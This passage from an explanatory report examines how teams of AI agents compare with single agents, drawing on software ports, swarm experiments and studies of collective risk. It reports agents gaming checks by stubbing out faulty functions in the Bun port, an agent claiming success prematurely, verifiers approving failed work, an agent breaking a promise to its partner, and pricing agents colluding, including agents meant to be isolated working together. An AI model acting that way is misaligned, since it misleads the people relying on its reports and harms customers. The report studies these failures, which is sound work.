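Cursor has also used long-running agents to replace the framework behind its own editor's interface. The work took over three weeks and still needed careful review when Lin wrote about it. The Decoder lists other projects in progress, including an Excel clone of 1.6 million lines. Lin credits a single long-running agent with a 25-fold speed-up in video rendering, the only result in his first post that Cursor had already accepted for release.

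### The port of Bun

Bun is a widely used program for running JavaScript outside a browser. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wanted to move it from the programming language Zig to Rust, whose compiler catches many memory errors. Anthropic had bought Bun in December 2025, and Sumner used an unreleased version of Claude Fable 5 for the move.

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) reports that agents translated 535,496 lines of Zig into Rust in 11 days. The work cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's prices for outside developers. The agents worked in about 50 workflows, which are programs that hand tasks to agents and send the results for review. At the peak, four workflows ran at once with 16 agents each.

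For each piece of code, one agent wrote the translation, two looked for faults in it, and another applied the corrections. The reviewers saw the changed code but not the writer's reasoning, and were told to assume the code was wrong. In one case they caught code that compiled cleanly but would have freed the same memory twice. The group benefited because the reviewers hadn't seen the writer's reasoning, but a lone agent could get much the same benefit by reviewing its work in a fresh context.

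Sumner was far more involved than Lin. He spent three hours working out translation rules with Claude, tried them on three of the 1,448 files, and monitored the workflows for most of the 11 days. When something went wrong, he changed the workflow instead of correcting the code by hand. For example, about two minutes into the full run, agents began using commands that set aside or discarded one another's unfinished work. Sumner banned the commands and divided the agents among four copies of the code. Later, agents removed compiler errors by replacing the faulty functions with empty ones, until he changed the instructions.

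Bun already had a large set of tests, which did not depend on the language Bun was written in. On Linux, they make nearly 1.4 million checks. The new version passed all the tests on every platform before Sumner accepted it, and he confirmed that the agents had not skipped any.

Even so, the port broke 19 things that are known to have worked before, all of which Sumner's team has since fixed. One of these regressions came from a command that looks almost the same in both languages, but Rust leaves it out of the released program, along with any work it was supposed to do. About 4% of the new code is in blocks marked "unsafe", where Rust's compiler cannot give its usual guarantees.

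The best outside evidence is that people use the result. Prisma, a software company, launched a test version of a product on the Rust version. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, has run on it since June, which Willison confirmed by finding the names of 563 Rust source files in his copy. Of the three projects, this is the only one whose product is in everyday use, and also the one where the agents had the most complete tests and an existing program to copy.

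### Could one agent have done it with more time?

A rough upper limit on how long one agent would need is the peak number of agents multiplied by how long they worked.

| Project | Agents at peak | Time taken | Cost | Upper limit for one agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C compiler | 16 | 2 weeks | just under $20,000 | 32 weeks |
| Cursor's browser | about 2,000 | about 1 week | not published | 38 years |
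| Bun in Rust | 64 | 11 days | about $165,000 | 1.9 years |

The true figures would be lower, perhaps much lower, because the number of agents was sometimes below its peak, and a lone agent would not lose time to conflicting changes or to fixing a bug that 15 others had already fixed.

One agent could probably have built the compiler. Every session started with an empty context and relied on notes and code from earlier sessions, so a lone agent could have run the same 2,000 sessions one after another, with at least as much information at each step as the team had. The model's ability was the bigger obstacle. The previous version, Claude Opus 4.5, could produce a working compiler, but not one that could compile any large real program.

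In the separate-agents baseline, sixteen agents that could not share code would each have had about $1,250 to spend, and each would presumably have produced an unfinished compiler. The relevant comparison is therefore with one long run.

One agent could in principle have ported Bun too, but the delay might have made the port useless. The developers would have had to either stop improving Bun for up to two years or keep changing the program while the agent translated it. Sumner had already ruled out a rewrite by human engineers because it would delay other work for a year. The team's speed was therefore essential, but it came mostly from workflows that divided up the files and errors, so the agents had little need to talk to each other.

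Lin tried building the browser with one agent. Claude Opus 4.5 lost track of what it was doing and reported success far too early. With newer OpenAI models and better software around them, his system could build a simple browser without JavaScript, but he judged that building a complete one with one agent would be "prohibitively slow". His judgment is about how long the work would take, and the run with 2,000 agents didn't produce a complete browser either.

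*One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch* (Willison, 2026) reports that someone irritated by the publicity around Cursor then built a browser in three days by directing a single agent. It has 20,000 lines of code, about an eightieth of Cursor's 1.6 million, and displays pages without any third-party Rust libraries. This isn't a controlled comparison, because the person could correct the agent along the way and the two browsers have different features. But it suggests that displaying ordinary pages didn't require a swarm, and that the number of lines is a poor measure of what a swarm has achieved. The number of tokens processed, which Lin found grew in proportion to the number of agents, is a poor measure too.

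These projects are good evidence that teams can finish large programs much sooner than one agent could, but they give little reason to think that one agent couldn't have built the same programs.

### Swarms that tried to make a game

Anthropic has tested more systematically how well agents build on each other's work. Alongside its search for software flaws with 45 agents, it asked swarms of 10 to 80 agents to create a browser-based text fantasy game. Each swarm had 12 hours, a forum and a shared store of code. Anthropic tried five models and three prompts for organising the agents. The first prompt told them to form teams, the second also specified which teams, such as programmers and play testers, and the third put a "CEO" in charge.

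All the games were bad. They ran at a speed unsuited to people, their interfaces were baffling, and they were very hard to learn. The three prompts made little difference. Anthropic concludes that models have poor taste in games and still need a lot of human direction.

The models did differ in how they worked together, which Anthropic measured in two ways. One was the merge fraction, the share of the agents' pull requests (proposed changes to the shared code) that had been merged by the end of the run.

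Code sharing measures how far agents worked on the same files. For one file, it is the proportion that other agents wrote. An agent's overall score is the average across its files, with more weight on files where it wrote a larger share:

code sharing = Σ wᵢ(1 − wᵢ) / Σ wᵢ

Here wᵢ is the fraction of file i that the agent wrote. An agent that wrote 90% of one file and 20% of another scores (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.8) / 1.1, or about 0.23. An agent that shares no files scores 0. If ten agents each write a tenth of every file, they all score 0.9.

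Code sharing and merge success need to be measured together, because agents can score highly on code sharing by constantly interfering with each other and can merge everything by never editing the same file.

The older models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6, worked on the same files but merged few of their changes. In swarms of 80, Sonnet opened 876 pull requests and Opus opened 980, and both left most of them unfinished. Agents often changed the same code in incompatible ways, then gave up on the conflicting changes. This problem got much worse in larger swarms, probably because more pairs of agents could conflict. Ten agents form 45 pairs, and 80 form 3,160.

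Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 or Claude Mythos Preview merged most of their changes, mainly because they hardly worked together. The typical agent wrote nearly all the code in its own files, so its changes had little to conflict with. Claude Sonnet 5 was the only model whose agents merged most of their changes with relatively high file sharing, though sharing was low for every model.

Keeping agents apart can work. Cursor's planners tried to give workers tasks that didn't overlap, and Lin told Willison that most changes merged without conflict. But somebody must make sure that the separate parts work together. A game could be unpleasant to play even if its map, combat and interface each ran correctly.

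The Sonnet 5 agents worked together better but didn't produce a good game either, so merging code was not the only problem holding the swarms back. The compiler and Bun projects had tests that showed an agent whether its last change had helped. No such test exists for whether a game is fun, and the swarms had nobody in Carlini's role to devise a new test when they got stuck. Anthropic reports no games made by a single agent, so the experiment doesn't show whether working in a group made the games better or worse.

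### The AI Village

The AI Village, an experiment run by AI Digest that anyone can watch, gives agents even vaguer goals. Models from several companies each have a computer and share a group chat. They get a new goal about once a week.

In 2025 the agents raised about $2,000 for charity while viewers could join the chat and help. After the organisers closed the chat to people, the agents made $200 selling merchandise and recruited 39 participants for their own experiment, according to AI Digest's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*. The project's blog, AI Village, calls that experiment "a story of a lot of ambition and a lost experimental condition". In November 2025 the agents tried to create a popular daily puzzle. They spent most of the first 11 days dealing with technical problems and sent more than 120 marketing emails, according to an AI-written summary on AI Digest's site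 that warns it may contain errors.

The models have improved since early 2025, when OpenAI's o3 regularly abandoned its goals to work on spreadsheets and hallucinated that it had a phone or a budget. AI Digest had not seen these behaviors from GPT-5.2.

Yet when the organisers repeated the charity fundraiser in 2026, the agents raised only $510. Tekofsky (2026) explains in *More capable AI, less money raised* that most of the money in 2025 came from people following the agents' progress. In 2026 fewer people were interested, and they could no longer join the chat. The agents made several websites and a promotional video, but directed most of their publicity at other AI agents. On one small blogging platform for agents, Claude Opus wrote 187,270 of the 187,460 comments.

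The agents in 2026 produced far more material than the earlier agents but raised about a quarter as much money, which is a good reason not to judge a group by how busy it is. The fall in donations doesn't mean that the newer agents were worse at working together, since the audience, the rules and the models had all changed. No agent attempted the fundraiser alone, so the results can't be used to compare a group with a single agent.

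## When does a team do worse than one agent?

Several research groups have given teams and single agents the same tasks, and the teams often did worse. Some tasks are hard to divide, and sometimes one agent does well enough that partners mostly hinder it. Even on a task that suits a team, the members can lose information, repeat each other's work, approve bad results or agree too soon.

### Tasks that divide and tasks that don't

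The widest comparison is the Google study in which Kim and colleagues described the "coordination tax". They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six kinds of task. Each model worked alone and in four kinds of team: agents with no contact with each other, agents under a coordinator, agents debating as peers, and a hybrid of the last two. Teams generally had three agents, not counting the coordinator, and every arrangement used the same prompts and tools.

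| Task | One agent | Team with a coordinator | Team without contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | about 55% |
| Web research | 31.8% | about 32% | about 21% |
| Office work | 62.9% | 62.1% | about 56% |
| Fixing software bugs | 52.2% | 50.6% | 44.4% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 27.8% | 35.0% |
| Crafting in Minecraft | 56.8% | 28.2% | 17.0% |

Teams answered financial questions far better than one agent did because the work divides easily. One agent can read news about regulation while another reads company filings and a third looks at operations. With a coordinator combining their findings, the success rate rose by a relative 80.8%.

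In the Minecraft task, where each step depends on the one before, all four kinds of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent. To make a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, placed the materials and crafted the item in three turns. A team gave the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third. But the lookup was instantaneous and every agent could already see the inventory, so only the third agent did anything necessary, and messages between the agents used up tokens.

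Teams whose agents debated as peers did slightly better than single agents on web research (34.7%) and office work (66.4%). Across all tasks and team arrangements, though, teams scored an average of 0.3% below single agents.

The budgets may not have been equal, although Kim and colleagues say they matched the number of reasoning tokens. Teams with a coordinator succeeded about as often as single agents overall but had less than a third as many successes per thousand tokens, which implies that they used about three times as many tokens. If so, the teams' losses are stronger evidence against them, and their gain in financial analysis is less certain.

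The teams without contact are also weaker than the separate-agents baseline because nothing selected the best of their answers, so their poor results don't show that extra attempts are useless.

### The 45% threshold

Kim and colleagues fitted an equation to all 260 combinations of model, task and arrangement. Leaving aside smaller terms, the predicted benefit of adding agents is proportional to

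0.040 − 0.236 × P

where P is the single agent's success rate, expressed in standard deviations above the average. The benefit reaches zero when P is 0.040 / 0.236, or about 0.17, which the researchers convert to a success rate of about 45%. Above that, the equation predicts that more agents make things worse.

Such a limit makes sense because when one agent already succeeds nine times in ten, a team has more successes to spoil than failures to prevent. But 45% is only a rough guide. Debating peers improved on single agents that already succeeded at 62.9% of office tasks, and a coordinator made results worse on command-line tasks, where single agents succeeded only 34.4% of the time.

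The statistics behind the threshold are also weaker than the single figure suggests. The data are compatible with values from −0.074 to 0.155 for the 0.040 in the formula, and the threshold would move a long way across that range. When the researchers allowed for the similarity of results within each set of tasks, the −0.236 was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.105). They call the threshold effect their most robust finding, but the main term that survived this check means only that scores are higher on tasks where single agents do well. The threshold did fit about 15 of 16 combinations of model and task set in bug fixing and command-line work, though each score came from only 20 tasks.

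The strongest models in the main study were GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all now more than a year old. Kim and colleagues also tested three somewhat newer models on web research. GPT-5.2 succeeded 45% of the time alone and only 48% in its best team, while Gemini 3 Pro rose from 36% to 50% and Gemini 3 Flash from 34% to 48%. This fits the idea that teams help most when a single agent does poorly. The equation predicted that the hybrid design would be best for all three models, but it wasn't the best for any of them.

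A stronger model can move a task from below the threshold to above it, so the 2025 results don't reliably show which tasks need a team today. The runs were also short, with an average of 4,800 reasoning tokens and at most ten steps for a single agent. They don't test jobs that run to millions of tokens, where one agent's context limit is a much bigger problem.

### How mistakes and messages multiply

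Kim and colleagues estimated from transcripts how much extra work came from coordination failures. They report this as error amplification, which was 17.2 times for teams whose agents had no contact with each other, 7.8 times for debating peers, 5.1 times for hybrids and 4.4 times for teams with a coordinator. These figures don't measure how much more often teams gave wrong answers. Teams without contact failed 63.0% of the time and single agents 53.4%, so the teams failed only about 1.2 times as often.

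Communication between agents reduced one type of error but increased another. Agents working without contact overlooked something they had already established at a rate of 24.1%, compared with 8.3% when a coordinator compared their reports. But hybrid teams, which had the most channels of communication, also had the most communication failures, such as misread messages and conflicting assignments. These occurred at a rate of 12.4%, compared with 1.8% under a coordinator alone.

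It also took time. The researchers estimated how the number of turns T grows with the number of agents n:

T = 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724

By this formula, ten agents would need about 157 turns on tasks that took one agent about seven. With a fixed budget, each agent would have very little left for its own reasoning. The formula comes mostly from small teams whose members exchanged messages in rounds, so it may not apply to a forum where agents can ignore most posts. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) studied a different setting, building web applications, and found that token use per agent was lowest with about eight agents. This does not show that teams of eight built the best applications.

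### Half a maze each

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) classifies the failures found in 1,600 transcripts from seven systems that assigned roles through prompts. It lists 14 types of failure in three groups: poor specifications, agents working at cross purposes, and inadequate checking. The list describes what went wrong in systems of that time. To measure how much a particular weakness lowers a team's performance, researchers have to compare agents with and without partners.

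Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025), in *The Collaboration Gap*, did this with mazes on a grid of six by six squares. They tested 32 models in three ways. An agent saw the whole maze, or it saw two copies that each hid about half the squares, or it had one of those copies and a partner running on the same model had the other. The partners had to agree on every move. The score was

(a − b) / a

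where a is the length of the shortest route and b is the distance still to go from the last valid position. A pair that gets six steps along an eight-step route scores 0.75.

About half the models solved the maze almost perfectly when they saw all of it. Roughly a third did significantly worse when they had to combine two partial copies of the maze alone, and nearly all did worse when they had to combine them with a partner. The drop from working alone with both copies to working with a partner best measures how much collaborating hurts performance, because the single agent had the same information as the pair.

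In one conversation, two agents running on Grok 3 had all the information they needed between them but described it differently. Both named squares by two numbers, but one gave the row first and the other the column. They didn't notice at once because the start, (1,1), and the goal, (5,5), mean the same either way.

Distilled models, which are small models trained to imitate larger ones, had some of the largest drops. When different models worked together, the result depended heavily on which one spoke first. OpenAI's o3 began by defining its coordinates, confirming the starting point and asking for the missing squares, while the weaker GPT-4.1 mini explained its symbols but proposed no system for naming squares. Letting a stronger model write the opening messages before a weaker one took over closed much of the gap.

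Agents can also lose information when they understand each other perfectly. Shi, Hussing and colleagues (2026), in *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably*, show this with a puzzle in which two agents choose between two actions. Alice knows b₁ and b₃, and Bob knows b₂, where each b is 1 or −1 with equal chance. The probability that the first action is correct is

0.5 + 0.20b₁ + 0.15b₁b₂ + 0.10b₁b₂b₃

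Suppose b₁ is 1, b₂ is −1 and b₃ is 1. Alice is initially 70% confident in the first action. If she tells Bob only which action she prefers, he calculates a 55% chance that it is correct and agrees with her. Alice cannot tell from his agreement what b₂ is, so they settle on an action that is only 45% likely to be correct. If they exchange probabilities instead, Bob's 55% lets her work out b₂ and change her mind. With this formula, agents that exchange only preferences choose the worse action a quarter of the time.

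Asking models to state probabilities in their messages often did not improve results on the maze task, because the stated probabilities were unreliable. It consistently helped to correct the probabilities so that actions rated 70% likely to be right were right about 70% of the time.

### Coding partners

Agents have more to disagree about when they write software together than when they solve a maze. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) contains 652 tasks in which two agents each add a feature to the same program. The features are compatible, but in 77.3% of tasks the reference solutions change the same code in conflicting ways. Each agent works on its own copy and can message the other at any time. A separate program then merges the two versions and runs the tests for both features. For comparison, a single agent adds both features.

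Pairs of agents running on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded about 25% of the time, roughly half as often as a single agent. Messages helped the agents avoid editing the same lines, and when an agent opened with a plan, the rate of conflicts fell from 51.5% to 29.4%. But pairs that could communicate didn't succeed significantly more often than pairs that couldn't, although they used up to a fifth of their steps for messages. In one case, two agents divided up the lines correctly but never discussed which values their code should use. Their versions merged without conflict, but the program failed.

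Khatua and colleagues examined 50 failures by hand. In 42% of them, one agent had explained what it was doing and the other carried on as if it hadn't, for instance by duplicating the work or overwriting it. In 32%, an agent broke a promise. For example, one agent said it had added a check at particular lines, and its partner relied on this, but the check was missing from the merged code. The remaining 26% were failures to communicate, such as leaving a direct question unanswered.

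On 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. If each added agent also meant an added feature, some decline was inevitable, because the team had more to get right. A 68.6% success rate for two features corresponds to about 83% for each, which would give 57% for three features and 47% for four. The actual decline was steeper, but the sample is small.

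*CooperBench* makes cooperation harder than it needs to be, because its agents cannot see each other's code or test the combined program before the end. The team that wrote the C compiler merged its work continually and tested the result, which shows much sooner when an agent hasn't done what it said it would. *CooperBench* is therefore better evidence about agents that can't check each other's work than about coding teams in general.

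### Checkers that approve failing work

Many developers add an agent to check the others' work. *TeamBench* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested this arrangement on software and data tasks. Its lead author, Yubin Kim, is also the lead author of the Google study. A planner reads the full requirements but cannot change files. An executor does the work but sees only a short brief and the planner's messages. A verifier compares the result with the requirements and approves or rejects it. The researchers enforced these roles with access controls, because a prompt alone would not stop one agent from doing another's job.

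Much of the planner's information seems to have been lost between the planner and the executor. The planner's messages contained 79% of the critical terms in the requirements, but only 24% appeared in the executor's commands and their results. The executor may have used some of the rest without repeating the words, so the true loss is probably smaller.

Verifiers approved 49.4% of the submissions that failed an automatic grader, while each model tested as a verifier rejected fewer than 19% of those that passed. If a quarter of submissions are good, and a verifier approves 81% of the good ones and 49% of the bad ones, little more than a third of the submissions it approves will be good. Some verifiers never looked at the evidence, and others repeated the executor's claim that the work was finished. The 49.4% excludes cases in which the verifier gave no verdict, and counting those as rejections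 lowers the figure to 22.3%.

In an experiment with Gemini 3 Flash on 155 tasks, removing the verifier raised the average score by 5.5 points, partly because verifiers sometimes changed work that was already nearly right. But *Global Coherence* (2026), which reanalysed *TeamBench* runs with six models on 28 tasks, found that pass rates were 11 to 12 points lower for teams without a verifier. The two analyses used different models, tasks and measures, so it is unclear whether verifiers help or harm on average.

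The reanalysis also shows that a grading rule can make a team look better. Under the default rule, teams passed 35.4% of tasks and single agents with the same information passed 15.9%. But many single agents failed only because they didn't write the sign-off file that the verifier normally produces. If those runs are counted as passes, the rates are 36.0% for teams and 31.1% for single agents, a difference that could easily be chance. The *TeamBench* leaderboard already counts such runs as passes.

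On the 155 tasks, teams and single agents scored almost the same on average. Teams did 15.7 points better on the fifth of tasks where single agents scored lowest, and 6.8 to 10.1 points worse on the three-fifths where single agents scored highest. This resembles the threshold in the Google study, but some of the pattern may be luck. A task can be in the lowest group because the single agent had a bad run, and a second attempt by either a team or a single agent would then tend to score higher. Repeating the single-agent runs would show how much of the difference remains.

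### Agreeing before the facts are out

In a hidden-profile task, the facts that everyone knows favour the wrong choice, and the group can find the right one only by sharing what each member alone knows. Psychologists devised such tasks in the 1980s to study discussion among people. Suppose four agents have to choose between two flats, and all the advantages count equally:

| | Advantages all four agents know | Advantages only one agent knows |
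|---|---|---|
| Flat A | Low rent, large rooms, near a station | None |
| Flat B | Garden | Quiet street (agent 1), new boiler (agent 2), good light (agent 3), low bills (agent 4) |

Each agent knows three advantages of Flat A and two of Flat B, so all four prefer A. But together they know five advantages of B, which makes B the better choice. If they begin by stating their preferences, they find that they agree and may stop there. If only agent 1 speaks up and mentions the quiet street, the other three see a tie and agent 1 still prefers A. At least two agents have to share what they know before anyone has a reason to prefer B.

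Anthropic tested groups of four agents on similar choices in hiring, investment and property, with 400 discussions for each model. A majority of the group voted for the right option in about 85% of discussions with Claude Mythos 5 and in 17–36% with the other models, while single agents with all the facts were right nearly every time. If four agents voted by coin toss, a majority would choose the right option about 31% of the time, so even after discussion, groups running on most models did about as well as chance or worse.

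A group can fail because an agent does not share a fact that only it knows, or shares it and then gives way to the majority. Anthropic says that both happen in discussions among people. Agents may also not realise that they have information the others lack. In the tasks from *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025), agents are not told whether their information differs. This makes the test hard, but it is realistic for agents that start with the same instructions and search different places.

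Making agents more willing to believe a lone dissenter would also make them easier for an unreliable partner to mislead.

### What newer models do better

The clearest improvement is in sharing scattered facts. Anthropic found that performance rose with the general ability of its models, and Mythos 5 was far ahead of the rest. But *Consilience* (2026) reports that in the 2025 study, which covered 15 models from four families, neither size nor general reasoning ability reliably predicted how well a group combined its information. The two findings are compatible if the skill improves unevenly or differs between companies.

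It is less clear that agents have become better at accounting for each other's plans, the main weakness *CooperBench* found. The newer Claude models in the game-building experiment merged more of their code mostly because they avoided editing each other's files. The main results on mazes and coding partners come from models released in 2025 or earlier, so they can't show how much of this weakness remains in newer models.

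There is less evidence of progress in checking. The *TeamBench* verifiers ran on three of the companies' smaller models and wrongly approved failed work at rates from 36% for GPT-5.4 Mini to 77% for Gemini 3 Flash. This wide variation suggests that a better model could check work considerably more reliably.

Better teamwork may still not give teams a larger advantage over single agents, because stronger models also do better alone. On the *TeamBench* leaderboard, working in a team raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's pass rate by 20.0 percentage points. Claude Opus 4.7, the strongest model tested, passed 35.6% of tasks alone and 37.8% in a team, a difference of two tasks out of 90.

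## What can go wrong in a group whose members behave well alone?

When a team of agents fails at its task, its user usually loses only time and money. But a group can also do damage that testing each agent alone would not reveal, because the damage arises from how the agents interact. This kind of harm is called a collective risk.

Agents that follow different rules can fail together, even if each rule works well when everyone follows it. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) demonstrate this with two simulated drivers in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*. They trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on American rules, under which drivers pull over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian rules, under which they pull over to the left. Together, the two models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training.

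### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues sort failures by the agents' goals and whether people want them to cooperate. Miscoordination occurs when agents share a goal but their actions are incompatible, as with the two drivers. Conflict occurs when agents with different goals reach an outcome that could have been better for at least one of them and worse for none. This can happen without hostility, as when agents use up a resource they all need. Collusion is cooperation that people don't want, such as sellers working together to keep prices high. This definition is broad enough to include the July 2026 case, in which agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate worked together.

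The researchers expect miscoordination to become less of a problem as agents get better at communicating and predicting each other. But conflict and collusion may get worse, because a more capable agent may be better at pursuing its own goal in ways that harm other people.

### When every agent makes the same choice

Agents can also fail because they are too alike, rather than too different like the two drivers. In Anthropic's experiment, 18 of 30 agents named their code branches "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission", although nobody had suggested a subject. These coincidences were fairly harmless, but agents that think of the same title are also likely to make the same mistakes.

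Suppose each of 30 agents has a 10% chance of making a particular mistake. On average, three will make it, whether or not their choices are related. If they choose independently, the chance that at least half of them make it is about one in 28 million. If they always choose alike, there is a 10% chance that all 30 make it.

Real agents fall somewhere between these extremes. If n agents each make the mistake with probability p, and the correlation between any two agents' choices is ρ, the standard deviation of the number of mistakes is

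√(n × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1) × ρ])

For the 30 agents, the standard deviation is 1.6 if they are independent, 4.3 if the correlation is 0.2, and 9 if they always make the same choice. Because the correlation is multiplied by n − 1, even a weak correlation matters in a large group. Among 1,200 agents, a correlation of 0.01 makes the standard deviation 3.6 times as large as it would be if they were independent.

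Correlation between agents' mistakes doesn't change the average number of mistakes, so it matters little when each mistake does a small amount of damage on its own. It matters a lot when a system can absorb a few mistakes but not many, or when agents are supposed to catch each other's errors. If five agents are each wrong 10% of the time, their majority vote is wrong less than 1% of the time when their errors are independent, but 10% of the time when they always agree.

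A shared system failed when Anthropic asked agents to manage job queues with limited bandwidth. With no other way to coordinate, the agents soon wrote programs that repeated their requests 30 times a second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted only 117 jobs. The repeated requests might have done little harm if a single agent had sent them, but all the agents were sending them at once.

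The ratio probably overstates the failure, because most of the requests must have been repeats. Anthropic also doesn't report how many jobs the system could have handled. If each agent cared only about its own jobs, the failure was a conflict rather than miscoordination, since they would probably all have gained from asking less often.

Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, found a similar failure that selfishness cannot explain. Sixteen agents each had to complete one job on either of two simulated servers. One server could process six jobs per round and the other two, so the group could have finished in two rounds by splitting its requests between them. When agents running on OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna could see the previous round's traffic, all 16 chose the larger server first. The ten it rejected all switched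 to the smaller one, and the eight with jobs left then all returned to the larger one. After three rounds, two jobs remained. All 12 groups followed exactly this sequence.

In another test, nine agents had one round left. They had just learned that the larger server was working again after a failure. If m agents choose the larger server and b choose the smaller, the number of jobs they complete is

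min(m, 6) + min(b, 2)

In all 24 trials with Claude Haiku 5.5, all nine agents chose the larger of two servers. They completed six jobs in each trial and left the smaller server idle, whereas seven agents on the larger server and two on the smaller would have completed eight. An agent that joined the eight others on the larger server had a two-in-three chance of success, but it would have been certain to succeed on the smaller one. Each agent had correctly understood that the larger server was available, but nothing led them to act differently from one another.

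The researchers then gave each agent a number without saying what it was for. With GPT-6.1 Sol or Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, groups whose members had different numbers spread out more across the servers and completed more jobs than groups whose members all had the same number. Across all groups, agents chose each server about as often as before, so the improvement came from members of a group choosing the same server at the same time less often.

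Using models from different companies only partly solves the problem of shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors are correlated, especially among accurate models and those from the same developer. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) found that models from different providers choose the same wrong answers more often than chance would predict. A group of models from four companies may therefore provide far fewer than four independent opinions.

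Mixed groups did better in *Flag Game* (2026), an experiment in which each agent sees a small piece of a flag and the group must identify its country. Engelland (2026), in *What a flag game teaches us about building better agent teams*, reports that accuracy peaked at around 16 agents and then fell as the groups grew to 128. Agents in large groups heard from only a few others at a time, and they split into camps. In one case, some insisted on France and others on Peru. The pieces each camp had seen could have been reasonable evidence for its answer.

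In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026), seven small models repeatedly decided whether to use a shared resource. When the resource could serve fewer than about half of them, varied models that learned from experience overloaded it more often than a baseline of identical agents. But Johnson calculated the baseline from independent coin tosses already set to the right rate, while the varied models did not know the resource's capacity. The result is therefore better evidence for independent choices at the right rate than for using copies of one model. The models were also of the GPT-2 generation, far weaker than any current agent.

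Anthropic suggests that agents could use a central forum to agree on common rules, though it says this depends on the model and its instructions. Discussion isn't a complete remedy, since some groups still fail hidden-profile tasks after discussing them. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) found that agents in debates agreed too early and ignored corrections at statistically similar rates regardless of the team's size, roles or model.

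### Sellers that stop competing

Anthropic tested collusion with a pricing game that economists call Bertrand competition. In its simplest form, sellers offer identical products, each sets a price, and customers buy from the cheapest. Suppose four sellers pay a wholesale price of 10, charge 15 and share 100 customers equally. Each sells 25 units at a profit of 5 per unit, for a total profit of 125. If one of them cuts its price to 14.99, it gets all 100 customers and makes 499. The others then have the same reason to undercut it, and so on until the price is barely above 10. In this competitive outcome, nobody makes much profit. The sellers would all do better by staying at 15, but only if none of them undercuts the rest.

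In Anthropic's experiments, three to eight agents paid the same wholesale price, and each tried to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately. In the first round, one agent pointed out that a price war "just burns everyone's margin", and by round 3 the agents had explicitly agreed on minimum prices.

Without a direct channel, the agents used a public list to match each other's prices to the penny. Anthropic counts this as collusion too, but sellers with the same costs can reach equal prices by competing. Distinguishing the two requires knowing how far the prices were above the competitive level, which Anthropic doesn't report.

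In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) did measure this, using four sellers that couldn't communicate. Their products differed slightly, so a seller could charge a little more than the others without losing all its customers. Each unit cost 1 to supply. Each seller made 0.08 per round at the competitive price of 1.33 and 0.20 at 2.05, the price that maximised their combined profit. If one seller cut its price to 1.50 while the rest stayed at 2.05, it would make 0.34 and each of the others would make 0.08.

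Lee ran each market 20 times for 200 rounds and measured collusion over the last 50 rounds as

(average profit − competitive profit) / (highest shared profit − competitive profit)

A score of 0 means sellers earned only the competitive profit, and a score of 1 means they earned as much as a perfect cartel would.

| Models running the four sellers | Average price | Collusion score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.91 | 0.79 |
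| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 2.29 | 0.72 |
| DeepSeek Flash | 1.51 | 0.24 |
| GPT-5 nano | 2.62 | −0.15 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 2.08 | 0.92 |
| One of each | 1.41 | 0.02 |

GPT-5 nano's sellers usually charged so much that they drove customers away, which was bad for both sides. The model's negative score therefore doesn't mean that its sellers competed.

Mixing models didn't reliably restore competition. Mixed markets averaged 0.31 and single-model markets 0.40, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The market shared by Gemini and Claude had the highest score of all, and the one with all four models had a score close to zero. That low score is uncertain evidence that variety helps, because its difference from the single-model average is no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

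Economists often explain collusion without communication by the threat of a price war, which makes undercutting unprofitable in the long run. These agents rarely retaliated. After the first 30 rounds, Gemini cut its price after only 22% of new undercuts and Claude after 18%. High prices may have lasted partly because the agents stopped adjusting them, though the effect on customers is the same. Lee used the companies' cheapest models with as little reasoning as possible, so stronger models might behave differently.

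Other research suggests collusion is fragile. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), two sellers exceeded the competitive benchmark by 22% and three by 36%, but four exceeded it by 11% and five by 3%. Giving the two sellers access to different data reduced their excess from 22% to 7%.

The way a company sets up its agents can also affect prices. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, tested agents selling identical products, for which the competitive price is roughly the cost. Agents that saw the full history of prices, including their rivals', kept prices well above that level. Agents that saw only a summary of their own results and revised their prices less often moved towards the competitive price. When the researchers tested changes separately, hiding rivals' prices and replacing the full history with a summary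 had the largest effects. A seller could therefore help keep prices high just by choosing what information to give its agent.

Simpler pricing software may already have had this effect outside the laboratory. Hammond and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations, which found that margins in markets with two competitors rose by 28% after the stations adopted pricing algorithms. Lee notes that margins rose when both competitors used the software, but not when only one did. Because the study includes this comparison, it is unusually good evidence that the harm came from interaction.

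### Agents with incompatible instructions

To study conflict, Anthropic designed an experiment based on behaviour it had seen in real use. It told three copies of the same model to translate the same program, each into a different programming language. The copies didn't know about each other at first. Each instruction would have been an ordinary job for a single agent, but the three copies could not all succeed. Anthropic ran 120 four-hour episodes for each model.

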